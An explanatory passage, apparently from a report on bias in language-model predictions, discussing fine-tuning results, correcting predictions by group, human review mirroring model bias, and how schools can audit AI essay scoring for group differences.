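- **Chilean surveys.** Abeliuk and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on answers from two other Chilean surveys. Accuracy rose from 69% to 71% for the presidential vote but fell by about two points for abortion and the referendum.
- **Nigerian languages.** *AfriVox* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model, for three Nigerian languages and cut the rate of wrongly transcribed words by up to 54%.

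One likely reason for the difference is that the speech model was trained on the task it had to perform, while the Chilean training data did not include the questions in the test. A school that wants more accurate essay scores should therefore fine-tune on scored essays, not on general text by its pupils. It should include at least some essays from every group, because a group's accuracy suffers most when the training data contain almost nothing from that group.

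None of the survey, essay or psychiatric studies tested correcting the finished predictions by group, but the methods described earlier don't depend on the type of model. Suppose a model overestimates life satisfaction in one country and its errors there have a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers could survey 50 people there to estimate the average error to within about 0.6 points, then subtract it from every prediction for that country. This would not correct the effect of income, which the models also got wrong. Correction is harder when the model answers only "yes" or "no", because there is no risk score to recalibrate. Correcting essay scores by first language would mean giving two pupils with different first languages different scores for the same essay.

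Users who have enough outcome data of their own may not need a language model for the prediction. Linear regression predicted life satisfaction more accurately than all four language models, and users who train their own model can also reweight the data or collect more from a particular group.

Having a person check a model's results is not enough to prevent bias. The University of Washington (2025) described an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated language models and tended to mirror the models' biases.

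Whichever remedy users choose, they need to test it on their own groups. For example, a school could have teachers score a sample of essays without seeing the model's scores, then compare the size and direction of the model's errors for each group. It could also change one detail at a time, such as the stated first language or a few hedging phrases, and see whether the score changes. Because this compares each essay with an altered version of itself, it takes fewer essays than comparing different pupils. The school should try several wordings of the prompt and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.
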